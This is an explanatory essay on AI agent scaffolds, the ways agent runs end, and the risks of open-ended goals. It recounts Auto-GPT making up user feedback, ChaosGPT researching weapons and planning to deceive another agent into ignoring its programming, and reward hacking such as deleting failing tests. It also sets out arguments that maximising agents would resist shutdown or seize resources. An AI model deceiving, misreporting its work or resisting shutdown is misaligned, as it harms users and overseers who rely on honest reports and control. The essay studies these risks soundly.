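# The safety of AI agents given open-ended goals: stopping, harmful objectives and less skilled users

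## How an agent scaffold works and what can end a run

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions over many steps. On its own, the model only responds to text with more text, as in a chat window, and does nothing further until someone sends the next message. It cannot open a web page, run a command or save a file. The software around it, called the scaffold (many programmers say "harness"), carries out the actions specified in the model's output, records the results and calls the model again, sometimes hundreds of times. A run is one attempt by an agent at one goal, from the first model call to the last.

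Agents of this sort became widely known in spring 2023 through two hobby projects, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI. They appealed to users then, as they do now, because a user can state a goal once and let the agent work on it alone. But if nobody approves each step, it matters a great deal what makes the agent stop.

### The loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, the programming agent of the company OpenAI. Codex first assembles a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model answers with either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request that the scaffold carries out, such as a web search, a command or a file edit. After a tool call the scaffold appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole, now longer, text back to the model. Codex sends the full history every time, so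 the model's next step depends on what that record contains. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, documents the same cycle for its own agents. In simplified form:

```
record = [instructions, tool list, goal]
repeat:
    if person_cancelled or steps >= max_steps or cost >= budget:
        return "stopped early"
    reply = model(record)
    record += reply;  steps += 1
    if reply contains tool calls:
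        record += run_tools(reply)
    else if check(goal, record) == "met":
        return reply
    else:
        record += "not finished yet, because ..."
```

Real scaffolds add permissions, retries and parallel work. Simple ones leave out the check, and some leave out the limits.

Suppose a user gives an agent a harmless goal, such as "find the best headphones under $100 and write a report". In its first reply, the model requests a web search, and the scaffold adds a page of links to the record. In its second, the model requests three of the reviews. The reviews recommend different headphones, and one reviewer's favourite has since gone up to $109, so in its third reply the model requests current prices from two shops. In its fourth, it requests that the scaffold save a file with a table of five headphones and a recommendation. The fifth reply contains no tool call, only a sentence telling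 the user where the report is, so the scaffold ends the run and returns control to the user.

The goal did not determine when the run ended. A report written after a single search would have met it equally well, and so would one written after reading four hundred reviews. "Best" could mean sound, comfort or battery life, and prices will be different tomorrow, so one more search might always improve the answer a little. The goal also does not rule out opening a shop account to see members' prices, or buying two pairs to compare them, though hardly any user would want that. A goal like this, which does not specify precisely what counts as finished or which means are allowed, is an open-ended objective.

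In one example from Anthropic, the goal is "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, sees all three pass and reports back. The run takes four passes through the loop, and the reason it ends is clear. Anthropic warns that a prompt such as "improve this codebase" can run long. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* gives similar advice about "Make this better", which has no reliable completion condition. It recommends goals such as bringing a web shop's checkout delay below 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark while the correctness tests still pass. A drop from 180 to 135 milliseconds would not meet that goal, and no subjective judgement is needed to tell.

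A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so when the record of a long run outgrows that limit, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the scaffold sends again with every request. A user who wrote "do not buy anything" in the first message of a two-day run therefore can't be sure that the agent will still have that instruction on the second day.

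### Four ways a run ends

**The model's stop signal.** A stop signal is an output of the model that the scaffold reads as "the task is done". In Codex and in Anthropic's agents, it is a reply without tool calls. Other frameworks (developers' toolkits for building agents) encode it differently. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed seventeen frameworks and describes some that provide a dedicated "final answer" tool for the model to call, and one whose loop runs "until the role thinks it is time to stop", with a cap on iterations. Whatever the encoding, the model's own output ends the run. Bolin notes that the closing message may be a follow-up question to the user. It may also be an admission of failure, and a scaffold that looks only for tool calls will treat both the same way as a completed task.

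Some scaffolds check the model's claim that it has finished before they end the run. The check can be ordinary code, such as a script that runs the tests, or a second model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a `/goal` command that lets the user set a completion condition. According to Anthropic, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation so far after each stretch of work, and returns one of three verdicts: not yet met, met, or impossible. This second model doesn't run commands or open files. It can judge only what the first model has brought into the conversation, so it might well accept a false but plausible report of success. Codex leaves the decision to the working model. Its scaffold instructs that model to audit the objective against test results, files and logs before marking the goal complete. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes a stricter check,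 in which the agent submits a certificate of completion and a deterministic program compares it with a fixed description of the task and a tamper-proof record of evidence.

A check can also keep a run going. Without one, the agent stops as soon as the model stops requesting actions. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes an evaluator that "sends it back to work" each time the agent tries to stop, until the goal is met or a set number of turns has passed. This is what the user wants when the goal has a clear end point. If the condition is vague or unreachable, the check can keep the agent working with no clear end, so the verdict "impossible" matters a good deal. Checks also invite reward hacking, which means getting a good score by a route that the task's setter did not intend. For example, an agent told to make the tests pass might delete a failing test.

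**A hard limit** is a cap on steps, time or money that ends the run whatever the model outputs. It works without any understanding of the task, which is both a strength and a weakness. In the example of the failing tests, a cap of two turns would have ended the run after the model had read the files but before it had changed anything. The caps are also inexact. Anthropic's software adds up the cost after each response arrives, so spending can exceed the budget by the price of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they halt.

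Some apparent limits on a run are not strictly enforced. Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to a `/goal` condition, but the second model judges from the conversation whether twenty turns have passed, and no counter in the code enforces the number. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general problem with published code that keeps calling the model for as long as it requests web searches, with no cap on calls or time. Such a loop may well end by itself, but only when the model's output changes, which the paper does not count as a firm bound. Popular frameworks do offer proper caps, but developers sometimes omit them, set them badly or attach them to the wrong part of the program.

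**A person** can end a run. The Strands Agents framework lists cancellation from outside as a separate stop reason, alongside the model's normal finish and the limits on turns and tokens (the fragments of text in which models read and write). In Claude Code, a user can clear the goal or interrupt the program from the keyboard. In Codex, an interruption pauses the goal, and the user can resume it later. Withholding permission for a single action is a much weaker intervention, because the model receives a rejection message and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. All of these interventions require somebody to be watching. Anthropic also describes "proactive" loops, which a schedule or an event starts with no human present and which keep starting new tasks until someone turns them off.

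A run can also end because of a failure, such as a crash, an empty credit balance or a model that has gone offline. Nobody chose these endings, and we can learn little about the agent from them.

### Three occasions for stopping

A run should stop when the task is done, is hopeless, or is one the agent should not pursue. Whether a run should end is a separate question from what actually ends it.

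*Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) tested a separate "controller" that advises a running agent at decision points. When an agent asks to finish, the controller chooses "finish" if evidence in the record shows that the explicit requirements are met, and "verify" if requirements remain unchecked. During the work, it chooses between continuing, investigating further, recovering from a failing approach that the agent keeps repeating, and abandoning a task that is very unlikely to succeed within the remaining budget. According to the paper's subtitle, such controllers raised costs without improving success, so having the right options is evidently not enough. The rule for finishing is simple on paper but hard to apply to the headphones task, because the explicit requirements there amount to a price and a report.

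*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes infeasible tasks, where something necessary is visibly missing at the start, from "traps", where the obstacle emerges only during the work. In both cases, the agent should not proceed and should say what the obstacle is. More broadly, a task is impossible if an agent cannot complete it in the way its setter intended, and the danger is that the agent completes it in some other way. A less serious problem is that the agent wastes tokens on a task it cannot finish. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed capabilities that tasks required and found that agents often carried on regardless. Continuing until failure used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as stopping early, depending on the model.

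The last occasion covers goals that are harmful from the start, such as breaking into a stranger's computer, and harmless goals that can now be reached only by forbidden means. For example, suppose an agent is looking for the lowest price on headphones, and the cheapest shop shows its price only to logged-in customers. If the only way left to see the price is to log in with somebody's password that the agent found in a file, the agent should end the search. An overrun occurs when an agent continues after its task is finished, is hopeless, or can only proceed outside its permitted scope.

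The four ways of ending a run differ in how well they detect that a goal is done, impossible or harmful. A hard limit cannot distinguish these cases. A test script can detect little besides completion. A second model may also detect that the goal is impossible, but if it checks only whether the goal has been met, it will send an agent with a harmful goal back to work as readily as any other. Unless the developer adds a check for harm, the agent's own model or a person must detect it.

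### Refusals, filters, sandboxes and uplift

A refusal is when the model declines to pursue a request in both words and actions. Both are required because an agent can express disapproval and still make the tool call. Anthropic's software records "refusal" as a separate stop reason, so a developer can tell it from a normal finish.

A misuse classifier is a separate filter that detects and blocks dangerous requests or outputs. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes the basic pattern, in which one copy of a model answers the user's query while another screens it, and reports that this tends to work better than using a single call for both.

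A sandbox is an isolated computer environment in which an agent is meant to stay. Codex sends the model a message describing its sandbox, including the folders the model may write to and the rules for network access. Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies, and that tools from other providers have to enforce their own restrictions.

Uplift is how much better a person performs with AI than a similar person performs without it. A novice who completes a dangerous task with an agent's help shows uplift only if similar novices do worse without the agent.

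### What has changed since the first agents

Agents in 2026 run much the same loop as Auto-GPT did in 2023, but at a larger scale. *Codex Goal Mode Changes the Job From Prompting to Contract Writing* reports that OpenAI's changelog now describes Codex as able to work towards one objective for hours or days. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) describes running five to ten agents in parallel on an ordinary day, and delegating fully only where the stopping conditions are very clear.

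At the far end of the scale, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and that the solution came 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, an average of more than eight a second. Nobody can read that fast, so staff controlled the work by moving agents over from other problems, giving them a related result that a smaller group had found, carrying useful ideas between groups and swapping in a newer version of the model partway through. Despite its size, this task had a clearer finish line than the headphones task, because a computer can check a formal proof but can't check whether a pair of headphones is the best.

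The models themselves are far stronger. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long an agent can or will keep running. For GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, the figure was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Citing METR's latest update, published in November 2026, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models now complete tasks of about a human work week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly technical and have checkable answers, and Faisal adds that the same models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgement. Open-ended goals require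 a lot of that kind of judgement.

### Three questions and the evidence on them

When someone gives a system like this a broad goal, does it stop when it should? What does it do if the goal is harmful? What does it let less skilled people do that they could not have done alone?

The evidence varies considerably in strength. The public experiments of 2023 are vivid, but they are single runs of weak models. Theory can explain why an agent might lack a reason to stop, but it does not show that any actual agent behaves that way. The code of agent software shows which limits exist, though not how often runs reach them. Controlled tests measure behaviour directly, but in artificial settings that some models may recognise as tests. The best evidence about less skilled people comes from trials that compare people with and without AI, but these take so long that newer models have often replaced the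 ones tested by the time the results are published. AI providers and criminal investigators see real attackers, but only the ones they catch. Users' reports and incident investigations show what goes wrong outside the laboratory, usually without a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Tests of safeguards measure how much a limit, an approval step or a filter changes the outcome.

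## The first public agents and the goal of destroying humanity, 2023

In March 2023 Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, noticed people on Twitter asking ChatGPT how to start a company and then doing what it suggested. He wondered whether a program could take their place, and gave himself a weekend to build one, which he called BabyAGI. On 30 March Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, published a more elaborate program called Auto-GPT. Thousands of people tried the two programs, and one of them told Auto-GPT to destroy humanity.

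Like medical case reports, the evidence from that spring can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens.

### BabyAGI and Auto-GPT

Nakajima modelled BabyAGI on his own working day, as he explains in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*. He starts at the top of a task list, adds new tasks as he finishes old ones, and occasionally reorders the list. BabyAGI does the same with three prompts in an endless loop. The first has the model carry out the top task, the second has it propose further tasks based on the result, and the third has it reorder the list. The whole program was 105 lines of code. When Nakajima gave it the objective of building a mobile health company, it worked through a business model, a fundraising strategy, hiring and competitors.

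Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, notes that the original version of BabyAGI didn't execute its responses, although other developers soon built versions that could act on the internet. Given the task "research competitors", the original program would get a passage of text from the model and move on to the next item. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, written for a popular toolkit, describes an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

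Nothing in this design makes a run likely to end. According to sudoapps, a newsletter that analyzed both programs, BabyAGI's loop continues until no tasks remain. But the second prompt can produce new tasks every time the agent finishes one, so the list is unlikely to empty. Nakajima said of his first demonstration, "if I press go, it just keeps going".

A user of Auto-GPT gave the agent a name, a role and a list of goals. In each reply, the model wrote its "thoughts", its reasoning, a plan, some self-criticism and a command for the program to run. These commands let it search the web, read and write files, run code and start further GPT agents to handle parts of the work. Auto-GPT's standing instructions told the model to make its decisions "without seeking user assistance" and to "pursue simple strategies with no legal complications", according to a user who extracted and posted them on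 OpenAI's forum under the title *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*.

By default, Auto-GPT waited for the user's approval before every action. An early README (the page that introduces a project's code) for *Auto-GPT* also describes a "continuous mode", which dropped the approval step. It advises against this mode because the agent might never stop, or might take actions that the user "would not usually authorise". The user could stop a continuous run by pressing Ctrl+C. According to sudoapps, the model could also end the run with a command called "task_completed", a kind of stop signal that agents still use. Users could limit spending through their OpenAI accounts, according to the README.

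### What early users found

Tom's Hardware tried both agents that spring and found no practical use that either handled well. The most successful session was an Auto-GPT run to design a three-page website for an invented company. The reviewer asked for the pages as HTML files and added a goal to stop. "I shouldn't have had to set stopping as a goal," the reviewer wrote, but it seemed wise because the runs could go on for so long.

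The run ended after about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. The website was poor. The reviewer had asked for a privacy policy under which the company collected no user data, but the agent wrote one that allowed the company to collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour. In another session, the agent was writing a Windows tutorial and proposed testing the draft on a group of users, which the reviewer approved out of curiosity. About ten seconds later, the agent reported that it had refined the text "based on the feedback received", though there had been no users and the text had hardly changed.

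That episode matters for stopping as well as quality, because an agent that can make up feedback can also falsely report that it has finished, and in 2023 nothing in the loop checked either. The approval step was also weaker than it sounds, because a user could type "y -100" to approve the next hundred steps without knowing what they would be.

BabyAGI had the opposite fault and never stopped on its own. The reviewer asked it for five Windows tutorials. It listed five topics and wrote the first tutorial, but then it kept replacing the list and starting again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. It never asked for permission, and the reviewer eventually pressed Ctrl+C. The reviewer thought it would otherwise probably have continued until the OpenAI account ran out of credit. The goal was quite precise, and a line of ordinary code could have counted the tutorials.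 The agent overran because its scaffold kept no reliable record of what it had already done.

The program ran on a desktop computer, and its default objective was "Solve World Hunger". For that objective, the model generated proposals to collaborate with governments and establish food banks.

In practice, the limit people ran into was cost. Users of both programs paid OpenAI for each call to the model, and according to the Auto-GPT README, a full day's development could cost as much as $20. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that the most immediate danger was accidental bills, though he could also easily imagine such agents becoming difficult to control.

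### ChaosGPT

On 5 April 2023 an anonymous user posted a video of a modified Auto-GPT called ChaosGPT. The user had given it the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and five goals, which a thread on OpenAI's forum, *ChaosGPT*, lists with their descriptions:

1. Destroy humanity, as a threat to the AI's own survival and to the planet.
2. Establish global dominance, by gathering as much power and as many resources as possible.
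3. Cause chaos and destruction, for amusement or as an experiment.
4. Control humanity through manipulation, using social media and other channels.
5. Attain immortality, through continued existence, replication and evolution.

ChaosGPT's goals included survival and power from the start because a person typed them in. It is therefore not evidence that an agent might come to seek both as a means to some quite different end, as people who worry about AI often argue. The next section covers that argument.

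The user chose continuous mode. A warning appeared that the agent might run forever or do things its user would not normally authorise, and that continuing was at the user's own risk. According to Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*, the user typed "y".

The model's first reply contained a plan to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. Futurism reproduces the plan's three steps: search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article on the results, and design strategies for using the weapons in its long-term planning. The search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961 and the most powerful ever detonated. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reports that the model's next idea was to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons.

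ChaosGPT then started a second agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, to do more research on deadly weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT's output included a plan to deceive the second agent and instruct it to ignore its programming. When that failed too, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google on its own.

ChaosGPT's plan for gaining power was to manipulate people through Twitter. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* points out that the manipulation was to stay within the law. This was probably because of Auto-GPT's standing instruction about "no legal complications", which the user had apparently left in place beneath the new role.

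Know Your Meme's *ChaosGPT* preserves the two posts that followed, fifteen minutes apart. One named the Tsar Bomba and asked, "what would happen if I got my hands on one?" The other described human beings as "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and announced a commitment to eliminating them. When Vice looked, the account had 19 followers, and the project had had no effect on the world beyond these two posts. Within a week the second post had more than 400 likes, presumably because news sites had covered the experiment by then. The account later replied to individual users, telling one that "humanity is doomed". Judging from the forum thread, Twitter eventually banned it.

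It isn't clear how much of this the agent did alone. Futurism lists its tools as web browsing, file operations, communication with other GPT agents and code execution, none of which is a tool for posting on Twitter. The user may have added one, the agent may have posted by running code, or the user may have copied the text across. The video ends after about 25 minutes, and the reports don't describe any stop signal.

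ChaosGPT most likely ran on GPT-3.5, though sources disagree. The Decoder says it did, while the video's description mentions only the official OpenAI API (the paid service through which programs call the company's models), according to Know Your Meme. Attributions to GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI had released that March, seem to rest on how Auto-GPT advertised itself. Its README calls it "driven by GPT-4", and Outlook Business, for example, follows "ChaosGPT uses Auto-GPT" with "Auto-GPT is based on GPT-4". A commenter in the forum thread claims that ChaosGPT was using mostly GPT-4, but gives no evidence. However, according to a guide to Auto-GPT from the publisher Packt, the program's main loop ran on a "fast" model, by default GPT-3.5-turbo, and the "smart" model was saved for jobs such as writing code and summarising websites. GPT-4 may therefore have had a part in the run, but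 it probably didn't choose the steps.

If that is right, the episode with the second agent is the most informative part of the case. The same model, or a close relative of it, refused to research weapons in one conversation and planned to acquire them in another. The main difference was the text around the request. The second agent received only a request for help, while the main loop received a villain's role, five goals and a fixed format that required a next command every time. The refusal changed very little, because the scaffold added it to the record like any other result and Auto-GPT had no rule to end the run when any agent refused.

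### The paperclip run

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth, including people. Before ChaosGPT, Nakajima ran a milder experiment, giving BabyAGI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, recorded months later, he recalls that it began by describing the goal as "actually kind of dangerous" and made creating safety protocols its first task. This outcome is often retold as a refusal. He adds that somebody brought it to the attention of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, who remarked that starting with safety protocols was better than most big AI companies managed, and shared the post.

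Nakajima, a first-hand source, says the agent put a precaution at the top of its list, but he doesn't mention it dropping the goal, so his account doesn't describe a refusal. The original BabyAGI took no actions, so it could hardly have refused through its actions anyway. The caution may also just reflect the model's training. The paperclip story is common in writing about AI risk, and a language model trained on such writing will readily produce a warning when the word "paperclip" comes up. A goal that avoided the word, such as making as many staples as possible, would have been a better test.

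Still, it is odd that an innocent-sounding goal led to a safety warning while ChaosGPT's explicit goal of exterminating humanity led to a Google search. There was only one run of each, and the scaffolds and roles differed, so nobody can say why.

### A stunt or a warning

Many people at the time found ChaosGPT funny. One participant in the forum thread thought it was obviously a joke, and another noticed that the agent was making all the classic villain's mistakes, perhaps because the model had learned about world domination from films and cartoons. A third compared it to a troll bot rather than a hacker, and pointed out that it would stop as soon as someone switched off the laptop. A user of Auto-GPT's chat server wrote "This is not funny". Vice quoted the message and disagreed, "for now, at least".

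Others wanted the experiment shut down immediately. The most worried participant in the thread argued that an agent able to run its own code might break into something important, and that even a slight chance of success was too much. When told that GPT-4 was a worse hacker than a human professional, the participant asked what would happen with GPT-5. Because of the experiment, this person had come to support the six-month pause in AI development that some people were then demanding. Futurism also called the experiment "legitimately worrying", though mostly because of the human motives behind it.

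The people who laughed were right that the run itself was harmless. Such an agent couldn't produce a decent three-page website, and it had no way to get from a search result to a nuclear weapon. It didn't make its user more able to cause harm either, since anyone can look up the Tsar Bomba in a few seconds. This was also a single recording, which an anonymous person chose to publish and had every reason to make entertaining, so we can't infer from it how often such an agent would have balked.

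But the worried participant's point holds even though the run did no harm. A member of the public took free software, gave it the goal of destroying humanity and switched off the approval step, and the program pursued that goal from one step to the next. The only obstacle came from the second agent, and the program went around it. The run was harmless because the agent was incompetent, and that gives much less protection when the goal is smaller. The agent could already write hostile posts, and Kahn's article warned at the time that such agents could generate and spread misinformation automatically.

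None of this applies directly to the models of 2026. Leading agents now complete technical tasks that would take a person about a working week, so they cannot be relied on to fail as ChaosGPT did. Their willingness to pursue such a goal may also have changed, and finding out by how much requires measuring refusal rates. An exact repeat of the experiment would prove little, because a current model was probably trained on text about ChaosGPT and may recognise the joke. In 2023 the README advised against letting an agent run without approval, but running agents unattended is now ordinary, and companies sell agents that work this way for hours or days.

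## Why an open-ended goal may give no reason to stop

ChaosGPT sought power because its user had listed power among its goals. An older worry concerns agents whose goals don't mention power. It predates agents built from language models and is mostly about maximisers, which always take the action with the highest expected utility (the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability). A maximiser may fail to stop even when its goal is small and exact.

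### Thirty-two paperclips

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent uses spare resources to check its work, because it might have miscounted or one clip might not meet the specification. It would correct any fault it found, then keep testing. Each batch of tests adds less expected utility than the one before, but a maximiser would continue testing, and acquiring resources for the tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. In a version described in AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), the goal is a million paperclips, and the agent ends up converting the solar system into equipment for counting them.

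An agent may have no reason to stop if its goal gives no weight to the resources it uses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that success is worth 1 and failure 0, so the agent's expected utility is its probability of having succeeded. After the first count, that probability is 0.999. A recount would find and fix nine in ten of the remaining mistakes, raising it to 0.9999. If recounting has no downside, the agent recounts, because 0.9999 is more than 0.999. Now suppose that a recount also lowers utility by 0.001, perhaps because it uses electricity. The expected utility of recounting is then 0.9999 − 0.001 = 0.9989, which is less than 0.999, so the agent stops.

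An agent that values only paperclips has a reason to recount them only if the recount might lead to a repair, because reassurance alone would add no paperclips.

The cost doesn't have to be large, because each recount gains only a tenth as much as the last:

| Cost of one recount | Recounts before the agent stops |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 2 |
| 0 | never stops |

An agent will eventually stop if each further safeguard takes a fixed amount of effort. Bostrom worries that the effort would not stay fixed. A very advanced agent could gather resources with less and less effort, so it might keep adding safeguards indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns.

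In general, an agent will stop only if continuing has a downside, the goal has a threshold, or an outside limit applies. The downside may be spending money or losing the chance to do something else useful. A threshold such as "be 99.9% sure" would end the paperclip example after the first count, and a cap of two counts would end it whatever the probability. A deadline inside the goal also works, since checking after noon cannot change whether there were 32 paperclips at noon. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's later book, likewise suggests short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. The headphones goal from earlier is worse than the paperclip goal in this respect, because even an agent with no doubts about its work could always find a slightly better pair.

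Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so an intelligent agent would not necessarily find endless recounting silly. People find it silly because they have other things to do, but an agent with only one goal does not, and greater intelligence only makes it better at counting.

### Staying switched on and gathering resources

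Bostrom's other thesis is instrumental convergence. Some means are useful for almost any end, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue the same ones. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

The classic illustration is a chess robot. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, predicts that a powerful enough chess robot will resist being turned off and try to steal resources unless its designers are very careful. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explains why. The robot wins no games if somebody unplugs it, so that future scores very low and the robot acquires the subgoal of preventing it. If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying, it acquires the further subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently, because nothing in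 its goal gives a negative weight to murder. It also has a reason to break into computers, because more computing power would improve its play, and to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and tutors.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, boils the self-preservation argument down to a single sentence and reports that a nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining it to friends, while very smart people continue to dispute it. The logic is easy enough. What people can reasonably dispute is the premises, of which there are at least five:

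1. The agent picks whichever action it expects to serve its goal best, and no habit or rule overrides that calculation.
2. The goal depends on what happens later, so the agent can still affect it by staying active.
3. Staying active, or having more resources, helps the goal by more than it costs.
4. Nothing else that the agent values counts against the means.
5. The agent is capable of spotting the opportunity and taking it.

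Omohundro supports the premise about calculation by arguing that inconsistent agents waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. A system that can rewrite itself would therefore remove such flaws and come to resemble a maximiser. Bostrom is less sure that this pressure applies to all agents. He notes that an agent has little to lose by keeping inconsistent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit them.

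The argument is much stronger for goals without a ceiling, such as "win as many games as possible", than for goals that an agent can very nearly complete, because an agent has reason to resist being switched off only if the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Once the paperclip agent has finished its first count, further checking can add at most 0.001 to its probability of success, so it has no reason to resist if the drawbacks outweigh that small gain. Switching off the chess robot, however, would prevent it from playing any more games. Bostrom himself says that agents without easy ways to acquire resources may often find the effort not worthwhile.

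In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine what follows if an agent's desires are chosen at random. According to AI Frontiers, Gallow finds "grains of truth" in Bostrom's thesis but thinks it is a vast overstatement to call catastrophe the default outcome.

If the premises hold, they also undermine one of the three ways of stopping, the hard limit. Omohundro argues in his lecture that an intelligent system will treat any barrier to its goal as a problem to solve. A hard limit would then stop a maximiser only if the agent could not remove it, or would lose more than it gained by doing so.

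### Settling for good enough

One proposed remedy is satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. A satisficing agent that needed 99% confidence that it had 32 paperclips would stop after the first count. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* recalls the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people satisfice all the time and then move on to the next problem. Another commenter adds that nobody would pay the electricity bill for an agent that never stopped optimising.

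The rule's weakness is that it excludes only options that are not good enough. Seizing the factory and posting armed guards around the paperclips would give 99% confidence too, so the rule allows it as readily as the modest plan. The threshold can also be impossible to reach. If the goal requires 99.999% confidence but the agent's camera can never provide more than 99.99%, the agent will keep counting, as the maximiser did.

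Quantilization deals with extreme plans more directly. Jessica Taylor of MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed it as an alternative to maximising. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximiser whose task is to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. A quantilizer instead starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those people take when doing the same job. It ranks them by how well they serve the goal and picks one at random from the top fraction, such as the top tenth.

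If a thousand people each had to make sure that a box held 32 paperclips, most would count once, some would count twice, and a few would lay the clips out in rows and count three times. A quantilizer would copy one of the hundred most careful people and then stop, because nobody in the group would take an extreme step such as turning a planet into counting machinery.

A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of a group of actions makes any one action at most ten times as likely as it was in the original group, which limits the danger. *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, explains that a smaller top fraction makes the agent more effective but also riskier. The limit also weakens over many decisions. If one ordinary action in a million is a disaster, picking from the top 1% raises the chance to at most one in ten thousand. That may be tolerable for a single decision, but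 over a thousand such decisions the chance of a disaster could reach almost one in ten. The method also relies on the original group of actions being fairly safe. If people often take a particular unsafe shortcut, a quantilizer may well take it too.

### Do language-model agents maximise anything?

A language model trained to imitate human writing is a bit like the quantilizer's starting range, because it produces the sort of thing a person might have written next. It doesn't need to calculate an expected utility before it replies, and the scaffold doesn't calculate one either. In human writing, reports reach a conclusion and programmers move on once their tests pass, so a model trained on such text should have some tendency to stop where a person would.

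A May 2025 article in AI Frontiers says it is hard to imagine Claude-4 or GPT-5 neurotically recounting a user's paperclips, and that large language models "do not appear to be maximizers of any kind". This was an impression, not a test result. The article also warns that the trend could reverse, because reasoning models go through a second phase of training that rewards long chains of reasoning for reaching correct answers. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, which mastered board games with strategies no human had taught it. If models behave like people because they were trained to imitate them, this second phase may make them less humanlike.

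*Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (Herd, 2023), written within weeks of Auto-GPT's release, discusses scaffolds that turn language models into agents. Such a scaffold has the model break a goal into subtasks and decide when each is "adequately well done", which sounds much more like satisficing than maximising. Because these agents are given goals in English and also reason in it, Herd expected important parts of controlling them to be much easier than most people had thought. But Herd also warned that an agent may misinterpret its original goal or lose track of it among its subgoals, and that its behaviour will shift over time if it keeps learning.

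BabyAGI's endless loop of tutorials supports the warning about subgoals, because the agent had no utility function and the loop did not come from uncertainty about its counting. In the comments under the post, Herd suggests fixing such loops simply by asking the model whether its list of recent goals looks repetitive.

An agent can therefore keep working too long without being a maximiser. If a model would stop on its own, the scaffold can still recreate the paperclip problem by having a second model repeatedly send it back to work without a budget or a clear standard for when the work is done.

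### The case that language agents are safer

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, make the optimistic argument in much more detail. They compare language agents, in which they include Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, with agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. One such agent was supposed to win a boat race but received points for hitting targets along the way. It never finished because it learned to circle a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. Another learned to open chests with keys in a place where keys were scarce. When it moved to a place with plenty of keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys.

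They argue that a language agent would avoid both mistakes. Its user can write "Try to win the race", and it would collect only as many keys as it needed, because the model understands what keys are for. The agent also keeps its goals and plans as readable sentences, so people or other AI systems can spot a dangerous plan and disable the agent.

The paper gives a rough estimate of the benefit. It starts from Joseph Carlsmith's earlier estimate of about 10%, the product of four probabilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems will then seek power (0.65), that this permanently disempowers humanity (0.4), and that the result is an existential catastrophe (0.95). Halving the first and third probabilities and cutting the second by a quarter lowers the product to 1.9%. Dividing the first and third by ten and halving the second lowers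 it to 0.05%. These figures illustrate the argument but add no evidence for it, because the authors chose the reductions.

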